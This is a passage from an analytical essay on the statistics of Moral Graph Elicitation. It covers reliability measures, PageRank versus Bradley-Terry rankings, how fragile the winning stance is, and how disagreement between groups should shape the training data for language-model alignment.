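A developer who wants to know which stance is wisest needs a measure other than SSR. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) recommends measures tied more directly to the uncertainty in the ranking. One way to get one is to draw many random samples of participants, fit the scale to each sample and count how often each stance comes first. In the parenting example, curiosity would rank above family environment in about 79% of the samples, which is more informative than an SSR of 0.82.

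### Splitting the judges in two

Split-half reliability is the correlation between two scales fitted to the judgments of two separate halves of the judges. Researchers usually split the judges at random 100 times or more and report the median or average correlation. Each half has only half of the votes, so the result is too low for the full panel. The Spearman-Brown formula offers a correction:

corrected reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

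where *r* is the correlation between the halves. For example, it raises 0.79 to 0.88. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, point out that the formula was meant for tests made up of separate questions, but they find that it works reasonably well here too.

SSR can be too high when a few judges make many comparisons each, because its formula treats every vote as independent. Splitting the judges into two halves reveals the problem, because halves with different opinions produce different scales. Kinnear and colleagues analysed one dataset in which nine novice judges produced an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of only 0.26, and they repeat earlier advice to recruit at least ten judges. This was much less of a risk in the 2023 trial, where each of the 500 participants judged only three stories.

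Neither measure can detect an influence that affects all the judges, such as a charming story about curiosity. Such a story may even raise both measures by making the votes more lopsided.

### How reliable the scales are in practice

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, compared the two measures for 26 groups of judges, who had ranked essays, job applications, interior designers' mood boards and other work. SSR averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, with each piece of work appearing in 27 comparisons on average. Verhavert and colleagues conclude that SSR is a good guide to how well the scales of two separate groups will correlate. This is a little generous, because in their results the two figures can differ by as much as 0.3 in either direction, which they count as small. An SSR of 0.8 could go with a correlation of only 0.5.

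Kinnear and colleagues analyzed a larger collection of 101 datasets from 41 papers, about three-quarters of them in education. The median SSR was 0.91, while the median split-half reliability was 0.79. SSR exceeded 0.7 in 95% of the datasets, but split-half reliability exceeded it in only 67%.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten comparisons for every item, so that each item appears in 20, and aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. To test that threshold, they split the judges into two halves, calculated SSR from one half, and checked how well the two halves' scales correlated. When SSR was above 0.8, the correlation exceeded 0.7 in 32 of 35 datasets. The three exceptions are a reason to report split-half reliability as well. Kinnear and colleagues advise doing so for any substantially new use of the method, which would surely include judging the wisdom of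 moral stances.

Collecting more comparisons does not guarantee a reliable scale, because the number of comparisons explained only a little over a quarter of the variation in reliability between datasets. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) simulated judges whose true scale was known and checked how many comparisons it took for SSR to come close to the true reliability. They also recommend a higher number, at least 41 comparisons per item, so that SSR rarely falls more than 0.10 below the true value, or 72 for a limit of 0.05. Twenty comparisons per item may well be enough to produce a reliable scale, but SSR is then a less trustworthy sign that the scale is reliable. In simulations with 30 equally good items, SSR should have been zero, but it stayed too high until each item had appeared in about 25 comparisons.

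Crompvoets and colleagues also warn that SSR may be too high if judges would rank the items differently, or if the variance of the true strengths is below 1. When the variance is 1, a typical pair of items splits the votes about 80 to 20. Many pairs of moral stances probably split the votes more evenly.

The number of comparisons a scale needs also depends on the size of the true differences. The table gives rough numbers for an SSR of 0.8, assuming random pairing and strengths that follow a bell curve.

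| Standard deviation of the true strengths | Votes for a typical pair | Comparisons per item for an SSR of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 to 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 80 to 20 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 67 to 33 | 70 |

The middle row agrees well with the advice from Kinnear and colleagues, but moral stances may belong in the bottom row, as the parenting example does. A set of school essays includes some that hardly anyone would call good, whereas every values card describes something that at least one participant cherishes, and the same chatbot wrote all the cards. Organisers who adopted the 20 comparisons per item that work for essays could collect less than a third of what they need.

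### When other judges rank the same work

Recruiting a second panel tests reliability more directly than splitting one. Jones and Davies describe two independent groups that ranked the same 18 test answers and produced scales that correlated at 0.90. Five of the assessments that Verhavert and colleagues analysed also had two or three separate groups of judges. SSR was again roughly in line with the correlations between the groups, though it could exceed them by up to about 0.3.

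Some of these repeated assessments compared experts with other people. Nine professors of medicine ranked medical students' reflections on their internships with an SSR of 0.77. Thirty-five laypeople ranked the same texts with an SSR of 0.67, even though each text appeared in 30 of their comparisons and only 19 of the professors'. Seven recruitment consultants reached 0.88 on a set of CVs, while two groups of about 50 psychology students reached 0.62 and 0.66. However, the students made fewer comparisons per CV. Expertise didn't always matter, since students of interior architecture were about as reliable on mood boards (0.80 and 0.76) as their professors (0.75).

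The trial's participants were members of the public, so the medical laypeople are probably a better guide to them than the professors are. None of these studies shows whether a moral ranking would last, and Stone's repeat of Thurstone's study of offences suggests it may not.

### What happens when software pairs similar items

Close comparisons provide more information than lopsided ones, so some platforms use the votes they already have to pair items that seem about equally good. This method, called adaptive comparative judgement, can produce very high reliability figures. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners.

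Adaptive pairing can badly inflate such figures. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce an SSR above 0.8 even when the judgments are random and the SSR should be about zero.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* how adaptive pairing spreads the scores on a scale too far apart. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and the model then rates it very highly because it beat a strong opponent. Enough further comparisons between the two would correct this, but most assessments stop long before that.

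They demonstrate the effect with 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* describes the task as writing a diary entry or blog about something that had changed the writer's mind. Eighteen examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, and 16 other examiners compared random pairs of the same essays. The standard deviation of the estimated strengths was 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 with both sets of comparisons combined. The combined set had more than twice as many comparisons per essay as the adaptive set, which should not have made the scale look less reliable, but its SSR was lower.

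Digital Assess, a platform that promoted adaptive pairing, has since made its system less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped developing its own version. Hamilton and Tawn regret this, because adaptive pairing extracts more information from each comparison. They suggest using a different penalty from the usual one to pull the estimates back towards the middle. Their penalty reduced the adaptive scale's standard deviation to 1.91, while the one No More Marking uses left it at 3.76. But the right strength for the penalty depends on how adaptive the pairing is and how far apart the items really are, and nobody knows that distance in advance.

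Coin flips can produce a high SSR. Suppose 20 stances are equally wise and everyone votes at random. The software puts the stances in a row and compares each one only with its neighbours, ten times per pair. By chance, the estimated log-odds between two neighbours will vary around zero with a variance of about 4/10 = 0.4. These errors add up along the row, so the 20 estimated strengths will have a variance of about 1.4 on average. But the usual standard error formula treats the neighbours' strengths as known exactly, so it leaves out the accumulated error and gives an *MSE* of only about 0.22. SSR is then (1.4 − 0.22)/1.4 ≈ 0.84. With random pairs, *SD*² and *MSE* would be about equal, and SSR would be close to zero.

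Real adaptive software mixes the pairs more than this, so the example is extreme. Moral Graph Elicitation chose pairs by how close the stances were to each participant's own concerns, not by earlier votes. But most stances in its network connect to only a few others, and errors add up along such a network in the same way. A high SSR for the trial's graph would therefore be weak evidence that the scale is reliable.

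### How many votes one arrow needs

The trial averaged at most 15 votes per arrow. If 10 of 15 people say yes to a story, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would say yes runs from roughly 42% to 85%. If the public were evenly divided, 10 or more of 15 people would still say yes about 15% of the time.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes needed:

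*n* ≈ 2.63 / *δ*²

where *δ* is the distance between the true share of votes and 50%. This number gives a 90% chance of detecting the majority with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table applies the rule to moral stances, and its last column shows how many pairs the trial could have tested to that standard with its maximum of 1,500 votes.

| True majority | Votes needed per pair | Pairs that 1,500 votes would cover |
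|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,050 | 1 |
| 60% | 260 | 5 |
| 65% | 120 | 12 |
| 70% | 66 | 22 |
| 75% | 42 | 35 |
| 80% | 29 | 51 |

With 15 votes, organisers can reliably detect only majorities of around 90%. Lee stresses that failing to detect a majority doesn't show that two options are equally good. In a moral graph, a missing arrow between two stances that 15 people compared may just mean that the sample was too small to detect a majority.

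Unstable answers increase the number of votes needed. If noise makes a true majority of 70% look like 64%, that number rises from 66 to about 127. The table also assumes a neutral question, not a one-way story that pulls people towards yes.

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using the result to calculate the full number needed. In his example, one chatbot wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. Such a pilot can help identify comparisons that would take too many votes to be practical, but 50 votes are too few for precise planning because the interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 69%. The number of votes actually needed could be far lower or far higher than 731.

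### Why a scale needs fewer votes

The trial looks much better if we count comparisons per stance. With 1,500 votes on 85 stances, each stance could have appeared in 35 comparisons, well above the 20 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend. But essays are usually compared with many different essays, whereas the average stance in the trial's graph has arrows to only 2.4 others.

If the votes on each arrow split about 70 to 30, the gap between two stances joined by one arrow has a margin of error of about 1.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. For two stances four arrows apart, the margin is about 2.2, because the errors accumulate. If the same 1,500 votes had gone to random pairs, the margin would have been about 1.0 for any two stances, including those that nobody compared. But most random pairs would make little sense, because the trial's stances belong to different contexts. This is another reason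 to build a separate scale for each context.

Suppose one context has ten stances, which form 45 pairs, and each participant judges three pairs. Following the advice from Kinnear and colleagues would take 100 comparisons, or 34 participants. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per stance, which would take 205 comparisons in total, or 69 participants. Testing every pair separately for a 70% majority would take 2,970 votes, or 990 participants.

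A scale needs far fewer votes because each vote helps to place all ten stances, but this works only if the stances lie on one scale. Even then, 205 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 0.9 on the gap between two stances, so one would have to beat the other in about 71% of votes before their order was clear. That is precise enough to separate strong stances from weak ones, but not to pick the best of several strong ones.

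Organisers could do this by first building a scale from random pairs, then recruiting new participants to compare only the top few stances, with enough votes on each pair to detect the size of majority they care about. They should analyse the second set of votes separately, because adding them to the first scale would bring back some of the problems of adaptive pairing, and because a stance may have reached the top partly by luck.

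*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large study in which people compared text-to-speech systems for Indian languages, measured how many raters are needed for a stable ranking. It took about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven, counting a ranking as stable if its rank correlation with the full evaluation's ranking was at least 0.95. These results are encouraging, but five or seven systems are easier to rank than 85 stances, and matching the full evaluation is an easier test than matching a new crowd.

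### From essays to moral stances

Teachers who compare essays have studied the same subject, read hundreds of similar pieces, and know roughly what an examiner is looking for. Whitehouse and Pollitt found evidence that judges need to teach at the level of the work they judge. The public has no comparable training in moral wisdom, and people who have raised a child or considered an abortion may judge the cards quite differently from people who haven't.

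Food may be a better comparison than essays in some ways. Kinnear and colleagues included studies in which ordinary people tasted cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza. SSR stayed below 0.8 for all three, although each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. People like different things, so asking more of them makes the average more precise but doesn't make them agree. Agreement on moral questions probably falls somewhere between agreement on essays and agreement on food, but only a trial can show where.

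An exam board can treat most disagreement between markers as error, because it wants them all to apply the same standard. Disagreement about moral stances may instead come from two groups, each with its own clear and stable ranking. If participants are split in half at random, each half will contain a mixture of both groups, so the two halves' scales could correlate well and hide the disagreement. Organisers should therefore also split participants by religion, politics or relevant experience and compare the groups' scales.

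Estimation error lowers the correlation between two groups even if they agree completely, but a standard formula corrects for this:

underlying agreement = *r* / √(*R*₁*R*₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the groups' scales and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of those scales. Suppose Republicans' scale has a reliability of 0.80, Democrats' has 0.75, and the two correlate at 0.55. Error alone would limit the correlation to about 0.77, so the underlying agreement is 0.55/0.77, or about 0.71. The groups share much of their order but not all of it, and a single ranking would hide the difference.

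High reliability is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from a bias that the participants share. For example, they might all prefer the gentler of two cards. The stories shown with the cards are another possible source of bias, which organisers can test for by giving two random groups different stories about the same pairs, including some that run in the opposite direction. If groups with the same stories correlate at 0.9 and groups with different stories at 0.5, much of the apparent agreement came from the stories, and recruiting more participants would only measure the stories' influence more precisely.

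## Picking the wisest stance from the votes

To train a model on a moral graph, a developer needs to know which stance the model should follow in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues choose the stance with the highest PageRank score. Other formulas can produce a different winner from the same votes, so the choice of formula affects what the model learns.

### How PageRank works

Google developed PageRank in the 1990s to rank web pages by the links between them. On a moral graph, we can imagine a walker who stands on one stance and follows an arrow to a wiser one. If several arrows lead away, the walker picks one at random. Every so often, the walker ignores the arrows and jumps to a random stance. A stance's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

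PR(*i*) = (1 − *α*)/*n* + *α* Σ PR(*j*)/*L*(*j*)

The sum covers every stance *j* with an arrow to *i*, *L*(*j*) is the number of arrows leaving *j*, and *n* is the number of stances. The damping factor *α* is the chance that the walker follows an arrow instead of jumping. It is usually 0.85, which *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (Selby, 2024) calls somewhat arbitrary. The walker always jumps from a stance with no arrows leaving it, because otherwise it would be trapped there.

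In the invented parenting example, curiosity beat discipline 30 to 10, a healthy family environment beat discipline 28 to 12, and curiosity beat family environment 22 to 18. Under a simple majority rule, an arrow runs from the losing stance to the winning one in each pair, so two arrows leave discipline, one leaves family environment and none leaves curiosity. We start by giving each stance a third of the walker's time, then apply the formula repeatedly.

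| Step | Curiosity | Family environment | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Final | 52% | 28% | 20% |

In the first step, every stance gets 14% from random jumps, including the jumps from curiosity. Discipline gets nothing else. Family environment gets another 14%, which is half of what leaves discipline along the arrows. Curiosity gets the other half, plus the 28% that leaves family environment along its arrow. As the step is repeated, the shares soon stop changing, and curiosity has the largest.

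### Three formulas, three winners

Counting wins and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths also put curiosity first in this example. But the formulas can disagree when most pairs have no votes, as in the trial's graph. Suppose there are six stances and people compare only five pairs, with 40 votes on each pair. Stance A beats B, C and D, each by 24 votes to 16, E beats A by 22 to 18, and F beats D by 36 to 4.

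| Stance | Wins | PageRank | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 28% | 0.41 |
| E | 1 | 33% | 0.61 |
| F | 1 | 13% | 2.20 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 9% each | 0 |

Stance A has the most wins. PageRank ranks E first because E beat the stance that beat three others. The Bradley-Terry model ranks F first because F won its only comparison, and by a much wider margin than in any other comparison. The model predicts that F would beat E 83% of the time, although nobody compared the two and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 95%.

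The winner can also depend on the damping factor. If *α* were below 0.6 in this example, A would overtake E, because the walker would jump away more often and each vote would have less effect further along the chain. Organisers who use PageRank should check whether the winner stays the same with other values of *α*.

PageRank ignores the margin of victory if it uses only the arrows. Organisers can include the margins by making the walker's chance of moving to another stance proportional to the votes that stance won against the current one. In the parenting example, without random jumps, this gives 37.2% for curiosity, 36.6% for family environment and 26.2% for discipline. Curiosity barely leads because the walker has to leave its current stance at every step, even if that stance rarely loses.

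Selby shows that we can correct this by dividing each score by the number of votes the stance lost (28, 34 and 58 here) and taking the logarithm. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the results are the Bradley-Terry strengths, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero. The gap between curiosity and discipline is 1.08, as before. If we add random jumps, the results no longer equal the Bradley-Terry strengths.

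*IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021) tested ranking formulas on crowdsourced comparisons of items whose correct order was known. Bradley-Terry came closer to that order than PageRank on two measures (0.859 against 0.803, and 0.879 against 0.856), and they tied on the third. Nobody knows the correct order of moral stances, so anyone who favors PageRank for ranking them has to argue from how votes should count.

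### Letting one judgment build on another

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that support for one stance should carry over to stances that other people judge wiser. In the six-stance example, the votes for A over B, C and D also help E, because other people judged E wiser than A. They compare this to hiring for an unusual job. If everyone in the world voted directly for a candidate, the result would be an average choice, but if everyone named the best person they knew, a recruiter could follow the referrals to someone exceptional.

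This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond direct votes, since most people have no experience of most moral problems. But it depends on transitivity, which the trial hardly tested. The comparison with hiring is also a little too favourable, because people who refer a candidate choose whom to name, whereas participants in the trial could vote only on moves for which GPT-4 had written a story. A stance could collect more arrows than another because GPT-4 wrote more stories that ended with it, which would raise its PageRank score.

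The evidence for the argument comes from the abortion scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to find conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These 60 conversations produced 20 different stances. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). As the organisers added more participants' judgments, this stance rose to the top of the ranking by PageRank but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the process finds expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

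This result is encouraging but weak. Most of the 60 participants expressed some other stance, so "Informed Autonomy" was not the shared view of people with this experience. Any stance that finishes first without starting there must rise along the way, so the rise adds little evidence. A high rank shows that the wider crowd accepted the stance, but it doesn't show that experience made its supporters wiser.

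GPT-4's own leanings are another possible explanation. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the reasons that people and ten language models gave for their judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the values in the models' reasons and 5.5% in people's. The task was different and most of the models were newer, but a model that appeals to autonomy so often might also write especially persuasive stories about it.

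A stronger test would define relevant experience in advance and track all the experienced participants' stances, not just the most common one. It would compare them with equally common stances from other participants, in several scenarios and with stories in both directions. If PageRank regularly raised the experienced participants' stances further, the claim that it finds expertise would be much more convincing.

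### How easily the winner changes

If 55% of the population considers curiosity wiser than a healthy family environment, a majority in a fresh sample of 40 people would still favour family environment 21% of the time, and another 10% of samples would be tied. If the majority changes, the arrow between the two stances reverses and they swap their PageRank scores of 52% and 28%. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% would take about 250 votes.

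The risk grows with the number of close rivals. If the best stance would beat each of three others by 55% to 45%, and separate groups of 40 people vote on each pair, it will lose at least one of these contests about half the time.

One arrow can also decide a stance's rank. In the six-stance example, E came first because of one 22-to-18 result. The stricter of the trial's two edge rules would probably discard such a close result. Without that arrow, A would win with 37% and E would fall to joint last with 12%.

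Even with many votes, the result of a close contest can depend on very few of them. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two language models, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers recommend checking whether removing a few votes changes the result before publishing a ranking, and organisers of a moral graph could do the same. The check also identifies the votes responsible, so organisers can look for careless answers or an unusual story.

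### Resampling the participants

PageRank gives no margin of error. Selby points out that it is an exact property of a network, while Bradley-Terry is a statistical model with a built-in measure of uncertainty. But organisers can estimate the uncertainty of either by resampling:

1. Draw participants at random from the original list until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all.
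2. Include all of each person's votes every time that person appears.
3. Build the graph again with the same edge rule and calculate the winner in each context.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report how often each stance comes first.

In the parenting example, with a simple majority rule and PageRank, curiosity would win about 68% of the samples, family environment would win 21%, and the two would tie in 10%. Curiosity would win more often (79%) with Bradley-Terry strengths, which also use the margins against discipline. Its lead is not secure with either formula.

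Organisers could decide in advance to name a single winner only if one stance comes first in at least 95% of the samples. Otherwise, they could publish the smallest group of stances that together account for 95% of the wins. Here, that group would contain both curiosity and family environment. A developer could then train the model to accept any stance in the group.

These percentages show how much the result depends on who took part. They are not the probability that a stance is the wisest. Like the reliability measures, they also can't show the influence of a story that everyone read. Organisers who commission several stories for each pair can resample the stories as well as the people, which would at least show whether the winner depends on a few stories.

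### Two groups in one crowd

Resampling the whole crowd can also miss a division within it. Suppose half of the participants rank curiosity wisest, family environment second and discipline least wise, while the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so the Bradley-Terry strengths are all zero. The three stances look equally wise, although every participant has a clear and stable ranking.

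With groups of unequal size, the winner depends on the formula. Suppose 55 people rank curiosity first, family environment second and discipline third. The other 45 rank family environment first, discipline second and curiosity third. The votes are then:

- curiosity beats family environment 55 to 45
- curiosity beats discipline 55 to 45
- family environment beats discipline 100 to 0

Counting wins and PageRank both rank curiosity first, and curiosity beats each of the other stances head-to-head. Bradley-Terry ranks family environment first and predicts that it would beat curiosity 63% of the time, but family environment got 45% of the votes between the two.

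Bradley-Terry fits the strengths so that each stance's predicted total of votes equals its actual total. When every pair has the same number of votes, ranking stances by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total votes. Family environment has 145 votes, curiosity 110 and discipline 45. Ranking by these totals is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens when developers train a reward model on comparisons from people with different values. Their result assumes uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give every option any score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the two rankings may differ if some pairs get more votes than others, as is likely in a moral graph.

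The Borda count favours an option that most people find acceptable over one that a narrow majority puts first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that critics think it favours bland options over distinctive ones. There is a good case for family environment as the compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people consider curiosity the least wise of the three. But a pooled Bradley-Terry fit could then bring back the middle-of-the-range stances that Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid.

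The Borda count's winner can also depend on which other values cards are on the list. If discipline had not been on the list, curiosity would have won by 55 to 45. Adding a stance that everyone ranks below family environment gives family environment 100 extra votes and makes it the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of others. In the trial, a language model decided which cards to merge, so those decisions could help determine the winner under a pooled fit.

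Developers sometimes reduce each comparison to its majority result before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of pairs they win. Curiosity would win again, but a 55 to 45 vote would count the same as 100 to 0.

### Fitting the groups separately

When organisers fit a separate scale or draw a separate graph for each group, the groups should judge the same pairs in the same contexts with the same stories. Otherwise, differences in the material could look like differences in values. Organisers should also choose the groups before they look at the votes, because if they try enough ways of dividing the crowd, some will show a difference by chance.

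Suppose 70% of the pooled votes from two equally large groups favour curiosity over discipline. Curiosity could have 70% support in each group, or 95% in one and 45% in the other. The majority rule gives the same arrow in both cases, but a majority of each group agrees with it only in the first case. Agreement across both groups is better evidence that a model could follow the stance without imposing one group's view on the other. The groups may still have different reasons for agreeing, or rank a third stance differently.

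A missing shared arrow is harder to interpret, because a small sample can miss agreement between the groups. Even if 60% of each group favour a stance, 20 votes from each would show a majority in both only 57% of the time. The trial averaged at most 15 votes per arrow, so splitting them by party would leave about seven per side, or fewer if independents form a third group.

The trial's evidence of agreement across party lines comes from cases in which a Republican and a Democrat both judged the same third stance wiser than their own. The Meaning Alignment Institute gave this agreement no special weight when it drew the arrows. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to endorse the values they had submitted and voted for, so they don't seem to have felt that the process worked against them.

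But a Republican and a Democrat would both say yes 49% of the time even if participants said yes to 70% of stories regardless of content. A better test would compare the two parties' yes rates for each story and average the size of the differences. Researchers would then shuffle the party labels among participants many times and recalculate that average. If the real average were no larger than the shuffled ones, party would not seem to matter much for these judgments. The institute's published data would be enough for this test, though the result wouldn't rule out that both parties were responding to the same persuasive stories.

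### How disagreement affects a trained model

No one has tested how the treatment of disagreement in a moral graph affects a trained model, but ratings of chatbot answers provide evidence. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Each response had about three raters, who disagreed to some extent in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways.

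| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that keeping all ratings reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since there were about three times as many ratings as responses. Requiring full agreement would leave only about 15% of the responses. Comparing average with majority ratings is fairer because both give at most one rating per response, and averaging still did much better. An average keeps some information about how divided the raters were, which a majority vote discards.

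The outcome was lower toxicity as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which does not measure how faithfully the trained models represented the raters. A developer using a moral graph would also need to check whether the model's advice reflected the range of stances people considered wise.

Training on different groups' ratings also changed the models. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's (a difference of 0.035), and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (0.049). Both differences were statistically significant, but the rule for combining ratings mattered more in this study, with a difference of 0.071 between averaging and majority voting.

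### What to do with contested pairs

The trial's organisers dropped contested pairs, which avoids training a model to treat a narrow majority as a moral fact. Klingefjord and colleagues say the resulting gaps make the graph pluralistic and leave room for the model's discretion.

However, a model may not use that discretion in a pluralistic way. Russo and colleagues found that language models matched people's judgments well when people agreed, but often gave the same verdict nearly every time when people were divided. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called an action acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models they tested are no longer the latest, so developers should repeat the measurement on their own model. If the pattern persists, dropping a contested pair leaves the question to a model that often favors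 one side much more consistently than the public does.

Organisers could instead keep contested pairs and record the votes for each side. A developer can then train a reward model to predict that 55% of people choose curiosity, rather than to treat curiosity as the correct answer. The record should include the number of votes as well as the percentage, because 8 votes out of 15 and 550 out of 1,000 are both close to 55%, but the first split may be chance and the second is probably a real division.

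Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate that raters used different standards. The researchers tested the model on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and it identified responses on which the two goals conflicted. When the range is wide, a developer could have the language model present both stances or ask the user a question.

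Even if the reward model reflects the division accurately, later training can exaggerate it. In the standard method, the chance of a response is proportional to its original chance times *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* controls how strongly training favours high scores. A 55% majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If a response based on curiosity and one based on family environment were equally likely at first, the model would produce the curiosity response 55% of the time with *β* = 1, but 88% of the time with *β* = 10. Developers who want to preserve a division therefore have to check the finished model's answers.

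Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models for different groups when a conflict is over power, which avoids the need for a single winner. Separate models make most sense when each group has a clear, stable majority and the majorities disagree. But they require enough votes from every group, and they go against the Meaning Alignment Institute's original aim of one model that people across political and cultural divides would all consider wise. Assigning users to groups is also a problem. A Christian girl asking about abortion might get the answer that most Christians voted for, even if she belongs to the minority who disagree.

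The best option depends on why a pair is contested. If there are too few votes, organisers should collect more before deciding. If most individuals are undecided, it seems reasonable to leave the choice to the model, provided developers check the choices it makes. If two groups firmly disagree, organisers should keep both stances in the graph with each group's votes, so a model can explain the disagreement or let the user choose.

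## Finding out what people mean by "wiser"

Even a ranking that stays the same after rewording, repetition and a change of crowd may measure something other than wisdom, so organisers also have to find out what participants mean by "wiser".

### What else people might be judging

The most obvious rival explanation is that people vote for the stance they like, and the trial's own story encourages this. Its narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth "in a more enjoyable and sustainable way", so a participant who votes for the more enjoyable life has followed the story quite closely. People may also vote for their own side, even when a card names no party or church, because a card about scripture or autonomy makes the side easy to guess.

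A card's text can also affect judgments, since a longer or smoother card may seem more thoughtful than a clumsy one about an equally good stance. In a talk about the method, Klingefjord told listeners to ignore a card's software-generated title and description and look at the list of things to attend to. But participants saw the whole card, and "Igniting Curiosity" is arguably a more inviting title than "Inspiring Discipline".

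The trial's definition of "wiser" favours broad stances because it rewards a stance that balances another against further concerns. But a very broad stance can have almost no content. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that an earlier public process for writing AI principles favoured vague ones, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". A values card could also win by being vague.

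Finally, participants may choose the stance they think other people would approve of. This would be especially damaging for Moral Graph Elicitation, because guesses about what most people approve of would favour the middle-of-the-range stances the organisers want to avoid.

### What people look for in a wise person

Klingefjord and colleagues chose the word "wisdom" because they think it gives most people the right intuitions about how stances should compare. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about those intuitions, although it concerns wise people, not wise stances. The researchers asked roughly 2,700 participants to imagine ten people, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and themselves, facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. Most participants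 compared one of the ten with each of the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings. They also rated how wise each person was.

Rudnev and colleagues found the same two dimensions in all eight cultural regions. Reflective orientation includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness includes caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. People who seemed high on one dimension usually seemed high on the other (a correlation of 0.69). The researchers suggest that this is partly a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the rating of each quality.

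Ratings of wisdom correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). Among people who seemed equally reflective, those who seemed more caring were usually rated slightly less wise, except at the top of the reflective scale. Participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, although they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more socio-emotionally aware.

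Both dimensions differ from the trial's definition, under which one stance is wiser than another if it makes the other unnecessary. Considering an issue from many angles is at least related to balancing one concern against another, but controlling one's emotions is not. A cool, analytical card could therefore seem wiser than a warm one for reasons unrelated to the definition.

This is only a possibility, since someone who thinks scientists are wiser than teachers may still not want analytical advice about a child. Also, the North American sample was 500 university students, and socio-emotional awareness had no significant effect of its own in that sample. More generally, ratings of how knowledgeable people were had almost the same correlations with the two dimensions (0.50 and 0.21) as ratings of wisdom did, so participants may not have distinguished sharply between being wise and knowing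 a lot.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what counts as wisdom. In the Berlin wisdom research, people talk through a difficult life problem, and trained raters score their answers against set criteria. If the raters agree, they are probably applying the criteria the same way. But their agreement can't show what untrained people mean by "wiser", because the training teaches raters what to look for.

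### Two dimensions on one scale

Two dimensions can still combine into a single scale. Suppose stance A scores 6 for reflectiveness and 3 for care, while stance B scores 4 and 6. If everyone gives reflectiveness 70% of the weight and care 30%, A beats B by 5.1 to 4.6. With those weights, every stance has one score, so the rankings can't form a cycle.

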